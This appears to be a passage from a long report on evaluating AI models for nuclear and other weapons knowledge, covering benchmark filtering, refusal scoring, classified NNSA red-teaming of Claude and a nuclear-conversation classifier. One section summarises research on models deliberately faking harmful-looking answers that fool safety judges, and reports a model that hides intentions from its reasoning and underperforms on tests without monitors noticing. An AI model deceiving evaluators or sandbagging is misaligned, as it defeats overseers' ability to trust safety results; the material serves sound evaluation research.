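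Filtering also makes a test's coverage uneven. The biology questions follow the making of a weapon from the first idea to its release, but they cover the most dangerous information least. For the release of pandemic pathogens, the researchers used only historical cases because anything more could have been sensitive.

The filter also means that a model's score stops rising once it has mastered the middle band, whatever else it learns. By February 2025, OpenAI was reporting scores of 86% to 90% on the biology questions from a later version of the benchmark, which had 3,668 questions in all. Two models at that level could get the same score even if they differed greatly in dangerous knowledge.

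The WMDP experts knew both the material they included and the material they left out, but for a nuclear version, a question writer without a clearance wouldn't know which public facts are close to secret ones. A writer with a clearance would know, but questions chosen for their closeness to secrets would reveal which topics involve secrets.

### Recall, missing steps and refusals

A model can score well on an open test by remembering answers or looking them up. OpenAI's hacking tests used puzzles from public competitions, and when deep research could browse the web, it sometimes found the solution in an old write-up. After OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or answers online, its success rate on professional-level puzzles fell from 29.6% to 17.7%.

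OpenAI had its nuclear questions written privately, and it called the larger set "fully uncontaminated". This means that the questions were not in the model's training data, but textbooks that answer them may well have been. Multiple choice makes the test easier still, because the model only has to pick out the right answer from those given. In a test with four options, a model that can answer half the questions and chooses at random on the rest will score about 63%. Multiple choice also makes questions about tacit knowledge somewhat less useful, since someone has to put that knowledge into words to write the options.

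Open tests also leave out important steps, some because they are secret, as OpenAI acknowledged, and others because they take place in a workshop. A written test also supplies the questions, and the Nth Country physicists considered finding the right ones a major part of the problem.

Refusals, by contrast, lower scores. Companies train models to decline dangerous requests, and a program that marks answers will count a refusal as a mistake. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-4.5 on long-form questions about biological weapons. The version without safety training scored up to 59%, depending on the stage of the work. The version with safety training scored zero on every stage because it refused to answer, so its scores don't measure its knowledge.

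In 2026, whether a model crossed a warning threshold depended on how its refusals were scored. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% if refusals and evasive answers counted as wrong and 90% if they counted as right, a difference of 16 questions. SecureBio, an outside biology tester, leaves refused questions out of the total, which would give about 86% here. OpenAI's warning level for this test is 80%, so the model exceeds it under two of the three rules. OpenAI uses the highest figure as a cautious upper limit. A tester can avoid the problem by using a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, but only the developer can supply one.

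### Answers that are wrong on purpose

A program can mark multiple-choice answers without understanding them. Tests closer to real misuse ask for written instructions, which a grader without the right answer has to judge largely by how they read. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that models can mislead such a grader. When asked for something dangerous, a model may write instructions that look dangerous but don't work, instead of refusing or complying. In one case, the model QwQ-32B explained how to make chemicals that do not exist.

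The researchers first measured how often models prefer this approach. They gave more than 80 models requests from ClearHarm, a collection of plainly harmful questions, and described three options: faking an answer, refusing or complying. They included an example of each option and tried to argue equally well for all three. Each model reasoned in writing, named its choice and then answered, so the researchers could tell a deliberate fake from a failed attempt to help.

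Many models faked answers. In Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models did so more often, but Grok 3 mini faked more than the larger Grok 3, and GPT-5 almost never did. Across 41 models, faking correlated weakly with general ability (0.21), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Panfilov and colleagues looked for a cause in one stage of training, in step-by-step reasoning and in a general tendency to lie, but found none. A tester therefore can't predict from a model's size or maker whether it will fake answers.

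In a second experiment, they told the models outright to produce answers that seemed harmful but were safe and flawed. They discarded refusals and passed the rest to eight automated judges, programs that safety researchers use to count successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals). The fakes fooled all eight, including StrongReject and HarmScore, which are meant to separate a model's willingness to answer from the quality of the answer. The original LlamaGuard did best, which the researchers attributed to its tendency to miss harmful answers in general. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes.

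The researchers could detect the deception from the models' internal activity. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical formula applied to that activity as a model writes, on examples of the same fact stated honestly and dishonestly. To check the probe, they needed questions with known answers, so they used EvilMath, a set of school arithmetic problems reworded to concern harmful subjects. They picked problems that a model could solve in a harmless wording, then told it to deceive on harmful ones. If it then answered wrongly, the error was very probably deliberate.

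They compared the probe with a second detector, GPT-5, which read each model's written reasoning and answer. The scores below combine the share of deceptions a detector caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Model tested | Probe | GPT-5 reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 74.1 |
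| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 0.0 |

The probe flagged more than 99% of the faked answers that the three largest of these models gave to the ClearHarm requests, but fewer than 5% of their answers to ordinary requests. The researchers could also change a model's behaviour by pushing its internal activity along the direction the probe had found. In QwQ-32B, this cut the share of deliberately wrong sums to 5% or raised it to 96%, which is good evidence that the probe had found part of what produces the deception.

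Both detectors have limits that matter for testing commercial models. A probe needs access to a model's inner workings, so the researchers could use it only on models that anyone can download. It also failed on models whose written reasoning did not reflect what they were doing. The other detector works only if the model writes down its intention, which models now do less reliably. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that when told to underperform on a test, it could underperform without the monitors detecting it.

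The experiments do not show how often released models fake answers unprompted, because the researchers either offered deception as an option or ordered it. The researchers also cite OpenAI and Anthropic for cases in ordinary red-teaming where a model seemed to comply with a harmful request but actually gave a safe answer.

### Grading without the right answer

A faked answer does the most damage in a subject like nuclear weapon design, because an uncleared grader has no way to check a paragraph about a secret design step. A chemist, by contrast, can look up whether a compound exists. If the grader believes the faked paragraph, the company will conclude that its model is leaking dangerous knowledge and may spend months fixing a fault the model doesn't have.

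A cleared grader with the answer key would make the opposite mistake. That grader would mark the paragraph wrong and might report that the model lacks the knowledge, when it had enough to avoid the right answer, because the key shows only that an answer is wrong, not why. Panfilov and colleagues could tell why an answer was wrong only because each harmful sum had a harmless counterpart that required the same arithmetic. A government tester could copy that design for the physics related to a weapon, but a secret step with no civilian use may have no harmless counterpart.

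A probe would not replace the answer key either. It can suggest that a model is being dishonest, but it can't supply the fact the model is withholding. It would also classify an honest mistake as honest, so a tester without clearance still would not know whether a sincere answer was correct.

### Why test in the open at all

Unclassified tests are still useful, but how useful depends on whether they are published. OpenAI's 309 nuclear questions are unclassified but private. The company could use them to see whether scores rose from one model to the next, but outsiders could not check the results. WMDP is also unclassified, but it is public, so anyone can run it and check a company's figure. However, published questions spread across the web and may end up in training data. OpenAI treats WMDP as contaminated for this reason, although web access raised deep research's score by only three points.

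Li and colleagues released their benchmark partly in protest at private testing. They argued that private testing held back research on reducing misuse, and that it covered so few routes to harm that a low score offered little reassurance. The second complaint applies at least as strongly to a secret test, whose coverage outsiders can't inspect.

Outsiders can also find mistakes in a test they can see. SEC-bench Pro is a public benchmark of 183 real flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. While testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that the benchmark's automatic grader could not reliably determine whether a model had found the right flaw, so even a perfect model would have lost marks. OpenAI built a better grader and told the benchmark's maintainers. Readers can also check the description of a private test, even a short one. For example, the OpenAI card for o3-mini describes 87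 expert questions on "nine topics" but lists ten topics.

Open methods are also the easiest way to measure uplift, because the baseline is what people can already find in public. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to assess whether access to a model materially improves a non-expert's ability to plan an attack, compared with public tools alone. Recruiting participants and giving half of them a model requires no secret material, but judging whether a nuclear plan would work may still require someone with a Q clearance.

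## 2024: the first frontier model tested inside a Top Secret system

In April 2024 NNSA testers who were cleared to know the right answers began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic, on a computer system approved for Top Secret information. Anthropic later described itself as the first developer of frontier models (the most advanced models of their time) to take part in such a test. It wrote that the aim was to learn how language models might add to nuclear dangers or help reduce them.

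The public learned of the test seven months later, when Axios published *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* on November 14, 2024. The pilot programme was to run until February 2025 and include a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October, President Joe Biden had issued a memorandum calling on the Department of Energy to test AI models in classified settings, which the NNSA had already been doing for half a year. Axios said it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the coming change of president. This one initially did, and in August 2025 Anthropic reported that NNSA staff had red-teamed its models for a year and that the evaluations were continuing.

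### How the test worked

A language model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and the software that runs them. Customers normally don't receive the weights. They send text to the company's servers and get an answer back. For a secret test, the company has to send the testers a copy of the model. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for the government. The copy ran in a Top Secret cloud that Amazon operates for cleared users and keeps separate from its public service.

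Such a copy does not change after the transfer, while the company keeps improving the models it sells. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, so the NNSA would have been testing an eight-month-old model by the planned end of the pilot in February 2025. Anthropic released its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that month. When the tests began with Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic was also selling a larger and stronger model, Claude 3 Opus. The results therefore lagged somewhat behind what the best models could do.

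Inside the cloud, NNSA experts questioned Claude and looked for ways someone could misuse it to develop weapons. According to Axios, they wanted to make sure the model was not sharing dangerous information. This could mean testing what information the model contained, or only what answers it would give. If the experts used the commercial version, refusals may have hidden some of that information. Anthropic's own biology tests often use a "helpful-only" version without safety training. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the NNSA received such a version.

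The secure system made the biggest difference to the grading. Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, an NNSA expert could compare an answer with classified knowledge, write down that it was correct, and ask a colleague for a second opinion. The expert could also spot an answer that read well but would not work, and question the model further after a promising one to see whether it could supply the next step.

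The last step was to tell Anthropic what the experts had found, although most of its staff had no clearance. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance". Engineers usually correct a model by reading the conversations in which it went wrong and training it on better answers. Anthropic's engineers could not read these conversations, so they might learn that a model had a problem without learning which answers to change. The NNSA later wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level Anthropic's staff could receive, and the company used it to build a filter for nuclear conversations.

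Very little else about the test is public.

| Part of the test | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Someone uses the model to help develop nuclear or radiological weapons | Which kinds of people, and what tools the testers assume they already have |
| Questions | Nothing | Their number, subjects and form |
| Answer key | Nothing | Whether a written key exists, or each expert relied on memory |
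| Grader | NNSA staff, working with the department's laboratories | How many people graded, and how often they disagreed |
| Threshold | Nothing | Whether there is one, and who would act on it |
| Result | That the tests took place | Every score, for every model |

Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. It did not make the findings public.

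### Why an ordinary chat window was not enough

A tester's questions can reveal a secret even if none of them states it. In the earlier varnish example, a navy chemist who asks a public chatbot forty questions about drying and none about temperature shows which problem worries the navy. A weapon scientist's questions would be at least as revealing, and if typed into an ordinary chatbot they would go to a company's servers. Anthropic scans conversations on its servers for signs of misuse and passes suspicious ones on for closer review. A test made up of questions about nuclear weapons would be among the conversations most likely to be seen by an employee without a clearance.

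Claude's answers are a second problem. If Claude correctly described a classified part of a weapon, the company's servers would hold a copy in the record of the conversation. The company would have no reason to think that description more accurate than any other paragraph, unless the tester's next message showed that it was. An expert who rephrases the question after a wrong answer and moves on after a right one reveals which is which. Livermore made its three physicists communicate in writing to avoid this kind of disclosure.

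The closed system mainly protects the expert's judgement of Claude's answers and the list of subjects that the government thought worth asking about. Any customer could ask Claude the same question from home and get an equally accurate answer, held on the same servers, but wouldn't know whether to believe it.

On an approved system the experts can write freely, because the whole record is classified and stays on that system. But a Top Secret system is not automatically suitable for weapon secrets that are Restricted Data, which has its own access rules. The experts would have needed Q clearances, and the cloud would have needed the Department of Energy's approval to hold such data. Neither the department nor Anthropic has published these details.

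### Can a model's answer be Restricted Data?

The secure system also let both sides avoid the open legal question of whether text written by a model can itself be Restricted Data. The legal definition depends on the subject of the information and does not mention its author, so on its face it covers a model's output. Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton University researchers, argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that gave instructions for building a nuclear bomb could well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled them from public sources. They rely mainly on Judge Warren's ruling in the *Progressive* case, since Morland had assembled his article in much the same way. They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976. By their account, the government classified his work and made it illegal to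 distribute.

Zhang and Henderson think the weights might be classified too. If anyone can download a model and get nuclear secrets out of it, its weights, or only those that hold the secrets, may have been classified from the moment training put the information there. If the company keeps the weights private and can filter the model's outputs, perhaps only the outputs are classified. The Atomic Energy Act's definition makes no exception for private models with filters, so this distinction is probably a better guide to which companies the government would pursue than to what the Act means. A company that only stores such weights may also have some protection, since officials have not read the Act as forbidding mere possession.

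Under the provisions that Zhang and Henderson quote, the government could convict someone of communicating secret information only if the person intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe that someone would use the information to do so. This test would apply to the company, not the model. Warren seems to have assumed that the magazine had reason to believe in the danger once the government had shown that the article could be harmful. Zhang and Henderson point out that AI developers have predicted the danger themselves. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that its models were substantially closer to posing serious chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks than a year earlier.

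A secret test could increase a company's legal risk. If government experts tell a developer that its model gives correct answers about weapon design, and the developer releases the model anyway, it can hardly claim that it didn't know. Vague feedback protects the company a little, though nothing suggests that the NNSA keeps its feedback vague for this reason.

The free-speech question is no more settled, since no higher court ever reviewed Warren's reasoning. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal paper on how the government could restrict dangerous AI research, Mark and Scher (2025) concluded that the First Amendment probably protects a language model's text when people use the model as a tool. They thought it probably protects the underlying algorithms too, but not the weights. They would also regard a government limit on releasing a model openly, or on giving customers access to it, as a prior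 restraint. Together, the two papers suggest that the government could restrict the weights more easily than the text, because the weights may be secret and free-speech law may not cover them.

The Department of Energy has little experience classifying private information. In 2001 it classified a private laser process for separating isotopes. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, first reported this as the only such case and then corrected itself. The head of the department's classification office recalled at least one other, which involved a similar technology. In both cases officials had a particular technology to examine, but the written declaration that the law requires for private information is hardly practical for a program that writes new text for millions of people every day.

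Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises these questions, and to tell developers how to get one tested. They argue that private conversations with officials might work for a few large companies, but that smaller ones will reach the same level of ability and need a clear procedure. They are most concerned about models with public weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. They add that the federal Act may override state laws on nuclear information from AI, so states may be unable to make up for the lack of federal guidance.

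### What Anthropic has reported since

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, covers nuclear and radiological risk in one paragraph. Anthropic states there that it runs no nuclear tests of its own, has had a formal partnership with the NNSA since February 2024, and does not publish the results.

The biology tests take up about twelve pages of the same document. In one of them, experts with doctorates used Claude to write out the steps for rebuilding a difficult virus and made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had originally treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. Readers who think this change too generous can dispute it, whereas nobody outside would know if the NNSA moved a nuclear threshold in the same way.

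Anthropic's risk threshold at the time covered all four types of CBRN weapons. A model would cross it if it significantly helped people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2023. Anthropic relied on partners for the chemical, radiological and nuclear parts. It wrote that the NNSA's results inform the design of safety measures, but a reader cannot tell how much they influenced the decision to release the model, or whether the NNSA also compares models with the tools of 2023.

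Anthropic had changed its threshold by September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 assesses the models against thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, which concern only chemical and biological weapons, and its table of contents lists no section on nuclear or radiological risk. The summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 that Anthropic (2026) published on October 2 describe risk evaluations for chemical and biological weapons, AI research and the models' own misbehaviour, but they also give no nuclear result. OpenAI had dropped its nuclear question sets from its reports by the same autumn. Both companies had once described their nuclear testing, one with scores and the other without, but they were now publishing less about it, although their models had become far more capable.

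### Other developers and the weapons laboratories

Claude appears to be the only model publicly known to have had this test. The Department of Energy refers to evaluating "frontier AI models", in the plural, but names no developer. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release, but OpenAI's safety reports of early 2025 described only unclassified nuclear tests. OpenAI has since agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, so getting a copy onto an approved system need not be an obstacle. That agreement covers using the models, not testing whether they would help someone build a bomb.

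The same distinction matters for the three NNSA laboratories that work on US nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Anthropic says "DOE National Laboratories" took part in the 2024 test but does not name them. Much more is public about how the three use AI. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Sandia is developing AI tools to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* (2025) says that about 10,000 scientists and other staff at Livermore were to get access to Claude, for work that includes nuclear deterrence.

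Scientists from several of the department's laboratories also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models at the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam" in February 2025. They gave the models problems from their own research, from searching the literature to planning experiments and writing code. Such trials can show whether a model saves an expert time, but a misuse test has to show what the model does for someone without the expert's training, who may not notice when it is wrong.

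Besides testing whether commercial models contain too much information about weapons, the NNSA is exploring how AI could speed up its own weapons work, from finding new materials to improving designs and manufacturing. An ability that would count against a model in a misuse test could make it more useful to the laboratories. This second interest makes it harder for outsiders to take the results on trust, though it is no reason to distrust the graders, who are probably the only people able to do the job.

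### After the break with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Defense Department unrestricted use of Claude. It wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or to fire weapons without human involvement. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. The Defense Department formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 4. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the designation bars the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations.

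The designation does not directly apply to the NNSA, which is part of the Department of Energy. It could have ended the tests indirectly, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have included Amazon. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the formal notice narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

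Trump's order was the greater threat to the nuclear work because it applied to every agency. An NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, March 6, 2026). The spokesperson did not say whether testing a model for danger counts as using it. An order against relying on a company's products would not obviously forbid checking whether they are safe, but the tests depend on Anthropic's cooperation and on a copy of its model in a government cloud.

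No public statement appears to settle whether the NNSA still tests Claude. The six months ran out at the end of August, days before Anthropic published the system card without a nuclear section. The timing may be a coincidence, because Anthropic had already applied its new chemical and biological thresholds to earlier models. Other secret work with the company went on after the order. In June a US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test how well its Mythos model could find weaknesses in the government's classified computers (carried by NDTV as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*). The official did not mention nuclear tests.

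## 2025: turning secret findings into a filter that companies can use

After a year of questioning Claude in the secure cloud, the NNSA's experts knew what a worrying nuclear conversation looked like, but they could not show Anthropic's engineers the conversations they had held with it. On August 21, 2025, the NNSA and Anthropic announced that they had built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to separate harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The classifier made some of the experts' knowledge usable outside the secure cloud. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter.

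The classifier, unlike a capability evaluation, looks for signs of what a user is trying to do with the model, so it is useful even to people who cannot tell whether the model's answers are correct.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA built it

The NNSA began by listing risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing nuclear weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic has not published the list or stated its classification level, so "shareable" here means only that the company was allowed to have it.

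Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that could run during a conversation. Such classifiers usually score each conversation and flag those above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones.

The NNSA and Anthropic needed conversations to test the classifier on, but neither could share its own, because the NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, modelled on examples that the NNSA supplied. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*.

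Basing the prompts on these examples made the test somewhat more independent, although the same agency supplied both the examples and the indicator list. If Anthropic had written the prompts from the list, the test would have shown little more than that the classifier had learned the list.

Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the cycle. It did not report whether it wrote new prompts for each round. If it reused the old ones, the final score is probably a little too high, because the engineers had already corrected the classifier's mistakes on those prompts.

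The arrangement also made it easier for cleared experts to comment. An expert who labels a question harmful reveals that the government worries about its subject, which can be sensitive, but doesn't confirm that any answer is technically correct.

### The published figures

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly, which headlines reported as "96% accuracy". Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first reported that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of harmless conversations as harmful, but later corrected this to say that it had missed 5.2% of the harmful ones.

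Anthropic did not state how many prompts were harmful, but the share can be calculated from its percentages. The classifier's only mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If the percentages come from the 300-odd prompts that FedScoop mentions, they would fit a test with about 230 harmful prompts, 12 of them missed, and about 85 harmless ones.

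With 230 harmful prompts, chance could move the detection rate by about three points either way, so the true rate for prompts like these probably lies between 91% and 97%. The result for harmless prompts is less certain because it is based on far fewer cases.

The accuracy figure depends heavily on the mix of prompts. A program that called every prompt in this test harmful would have been right 73% of the time. Very few real users want to build a bomb, so a useless program that never flagged anything would be right about their prompts almost every time.

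### What zero false alarms can show

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a fraction *p* of harmless conversations. The chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* harmless prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a clean result, statisticians commonly take the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5% as an upper limit, because a clean result would be quite unlikely at any higher rate. For small *p*, the limit is about 3/*n*.

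With 85 harmless prompts, the limit is 3/85, or about 3.5%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred would still have a 43% chance of passing 85 prompts without a mistake.

If, hypothetically, ten out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them at the reported detection rate. The number of innocent people it would also flag depends on the false alarm rate.

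| Assumed false alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | The test result taken at face value | 0 | All |
| 0.001% | Roughly what it takes for half the flags to be right | 10 | About 1 in 2 |
| 1% | The upper limit after a clean test on 300 harmless prompts | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3.5% | The upper limit after a clean test on 85 harmless prompts | 35,000 | About 1 in 3,700 |

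In the last row, the classifier would label 96.5% of the conversations correctly, slightly more than in Anthropic's test, but a reviewer would have to read thousands of flagged conversations to find one that was actually harmful. Anthropic would need to test more than 300,000 harmless prompts without a false flag to show, from that test alone, that half the flags would be right.

The table is a worst case in one respect, because most people use Claude for things like writing code or letters, which a nuclear classifier should have little trouble with. If only one conversation in a thousand touched on nuclear subjects (again an assumption), a million conversations would include about 990 harmless nuclear ones. The classifier would wrongly flag about 35 of them (3.5%), and roughly one flag in five would be right. A reviewer could easily check that many flags, provided the classifier almost never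 flagged the other 999,000 conversations.

In another respect, the calculation is too favorable to the filter. The formula assumes that the 85 prompts are a random sample of what harmless users write, but Anthropic made them up and acknowledges that they were clearer than real conversations. A student's awkward question about implosion for a history essay is more likely to cause a false alarm than a prompt written to be plainly harmless.

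### On live conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier as an experiment on some of Claude's traffic. It soon produced false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons back in the news, flagging some conversations that were only about those events.

Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, called hierarchical summarization, that reviews several flagged conversations together. With that extra context, the tool correctly identified the conversations as talk about current events. If a second stage like this cleared 99 of every 100 false flags (an assumed figure), the 35,000 in the worst case above would shrink to 350. But it could also wrongly clear a harmful conversation, and Anthropic gave no error rates for its tool.

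The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were testing harmful prompts as part of their routine work and did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, since nobody had written those prompts with the classifier in mind. But the red-teamers wrote deliberately alarming prompts, and someone who really wanted help with a weapon would have good reason to sound like a student. Anthropic described no case in which the classifier had caught such a person.

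Anthropic concluded that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic, but published no numbers to support this. The false alarm rate would be easy to estimate. Since nearly all conversations are harmless, it is almost the same as the share of conversations that the classifier flags. A company that processes millions of conversations could measure it far more precisely in a day than with any set of synthetic prompts. The detection rate is much harder to measure on live traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

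The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. In the system that Anthropic described in 2025, a flag led to further review, which takes staff time and somewhat reduces the user's privacy. When a classifier blocks answers, a false alarm directly denies the user a harmless answer. Anthropic accepts such errors in other fields. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it wrote that its hacking classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests because the model's greater skill called for a wider safety margin.

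### What a shareable list leaves out

The navy with the secret varnish, from the earlier example, could give the owner of a public chatbot a list of warning signs. The list could safely include "asks how to cure varnish for use in seawater", but not "asks about temperatures near 130 degrees", because that would give away the answer. Without the second sign, the owner could not tell a smuggler who had nearly found the right temperature from a hobbyist who was far off.

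The NNSA presumably faced the same choice with each sensitive indicator. It could make the indicator vague enough to share, which would also make it fit innocent conversations, or leave it out. Either way, the list is likely to be weakest on the steps the government guards most closely. The filtered questions of the public WMDP benchmark have the same weakness.

A list also leaves out most of the reasons behind it. A weapon scientist can work out whether an unfamiliar question could lead to something dangerous, but Anthropic's staff can only judge how closely it resembles the indicators they have. The classifier learned from those same indicators, so neither it nor the staff has much basis for assessing an approach that the list does not describe.

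The test could not reveal these gaps, because the NNSA's example prompts had to be shareable too. The 94.8% detection rate covers only the kinds of harmful conversation that the government was willing to describe to a private company. The NNSA could measure detection of the other kinds by running a copy of the classifier on secret prompts inside its own system and giving Anthropic only the overall result, but neither has announced such a test.

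Some nuclear dangers fall largely outside a list about weapon development. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum held workshops on nuclear security with a research centre in Vienna. It reported in January 2026 that the experts there considered the most severe outcomes to be the theft of material that could be used in a bomb and sabotage that releases a lot of radiation. They thought companies could study both without access to weapon secrets, by focusing on the security of buildings, materials and computers. But they found it hard to name any nuclear knowledge that would be harmful without an attack on a facility. A person planning a theft might ask about guard rotas, building plans and lorry routes without ever mentioning physics.

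The list will also become outdated, because the NNSA drew it up from conversations with models from 2024 and early 2025, and people may use much stronger models in different ways. Updating it would take continued cooperation, which became uncertain after President Trump's order of February 2026. Anthropic has listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the Department of Energy, though this may mean only that the joint development was finished.

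### Whether the list or the filter could reveal secrets

A leaked copy of the list would show which subjects the NNSA regards as signs of weapon development. Many are probably no surprise, since governments have said for decades that they worry about enrichment and plutonium. The selection could reveal more than any single entry. The Energy Department's rule on collections would have required its reviewers to consider the list as a whole before Anthropic could receive it.

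The classifier contains some of the same information as the list. Anyone who can run it freely, such as one of the company's engineers or someone who stole a copy of the program, could enter two prompts that differ by one word and see whether the score changes. With enough pairs, they could reconstruct a rough version of the list without seeing it.

Ordinary users learn much less if the classifier works silently, because they do not see the score. If it blocked answers, they would see some of its decisions. Blocking the answer to one question but not to a similar one would reveal as much as the official's "no comment" about the third country.

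People could still learn only a limited amount in this way. A flag shows that a conversation resembles something the NNSA called a warning sign, but not that a design would work, which is the fact that the rules on Restricted Data protect most strictly. False alarms also make flags less informative, since a user flagged for chatting about the news would learn nothing about weapons. The government can therefore make a filter safer to share by making it vaguer, but a vaguer filter will flag more innocent people or miss more guilty ones.

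The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a page about the industry body's work on nuclear risk, is similarly cautious about publishing on the subject. It warns of "information and attention hazards", meaning that a publication may reveal dangerous facts or draw attention to a dangerous idea, and promises that experts will review all material before release.

### Whether other developers adopted it

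Anthropic presented the project as a blueprint that any AI developer could follow in partnership with the NNSA and promised to share its approach through the Forum. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

The programming may well be easy, but another developer would also need the indicator list, which presumably requires the NNSA's permission. Ideally, the agency's experts would also check the results on that developer's model. The developer would have to run the model on its own servers, because it cannot make people who download a model run a filter alongside it.

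The Forum's members already had a private way to share information, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities, including nuclear ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), published that December, describes the agreement but does not mention the classifier. It lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Any of the other companies could have received Anthropic's method without the public hearing of it.

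In its January 2026 paper on nuclear security, the Forum named classifiers that "flag keywords" as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's account. It also suggested removing certain information from models or limiting what nuclear operators put online. The paper does not report that any other company had adopted the classifier, and it stresses how uncertain experts are about which safeguards are needed and which industry should provide them.

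At the end of July 2026, that paper was still the only nuclear item among the briefs, reports and announcements listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. Over the same months the Forum published several papers on hacking, AI agents and biology. No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or the NNSA's list.

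## 2025 and 2026: the argument over whether nuclear design knowledge is worth testing

AI companies have made different choices about testing their models' nuclear knowledge. Anthropic worked with the NNSA on such testing, OpenAI dropped its nuclear question sets, and xAI stated that it does not test for nuclear abilities. These choices reflect a dispute about whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people from building a bomb, and whether a model that has never seen secret material could supply that knowledge.

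### The case for testing early

Anthropic points out that power reactors and nuclear weapons rely on the same physics, so a company cannot make a model good at one subject and ignorant of the other. It adds that weapons information is so sensitive that a private company would find it hard to judge the risk alone. The company's engineers could remove every answer that alarmed them and still leave in dangerous ones they did not recognise.

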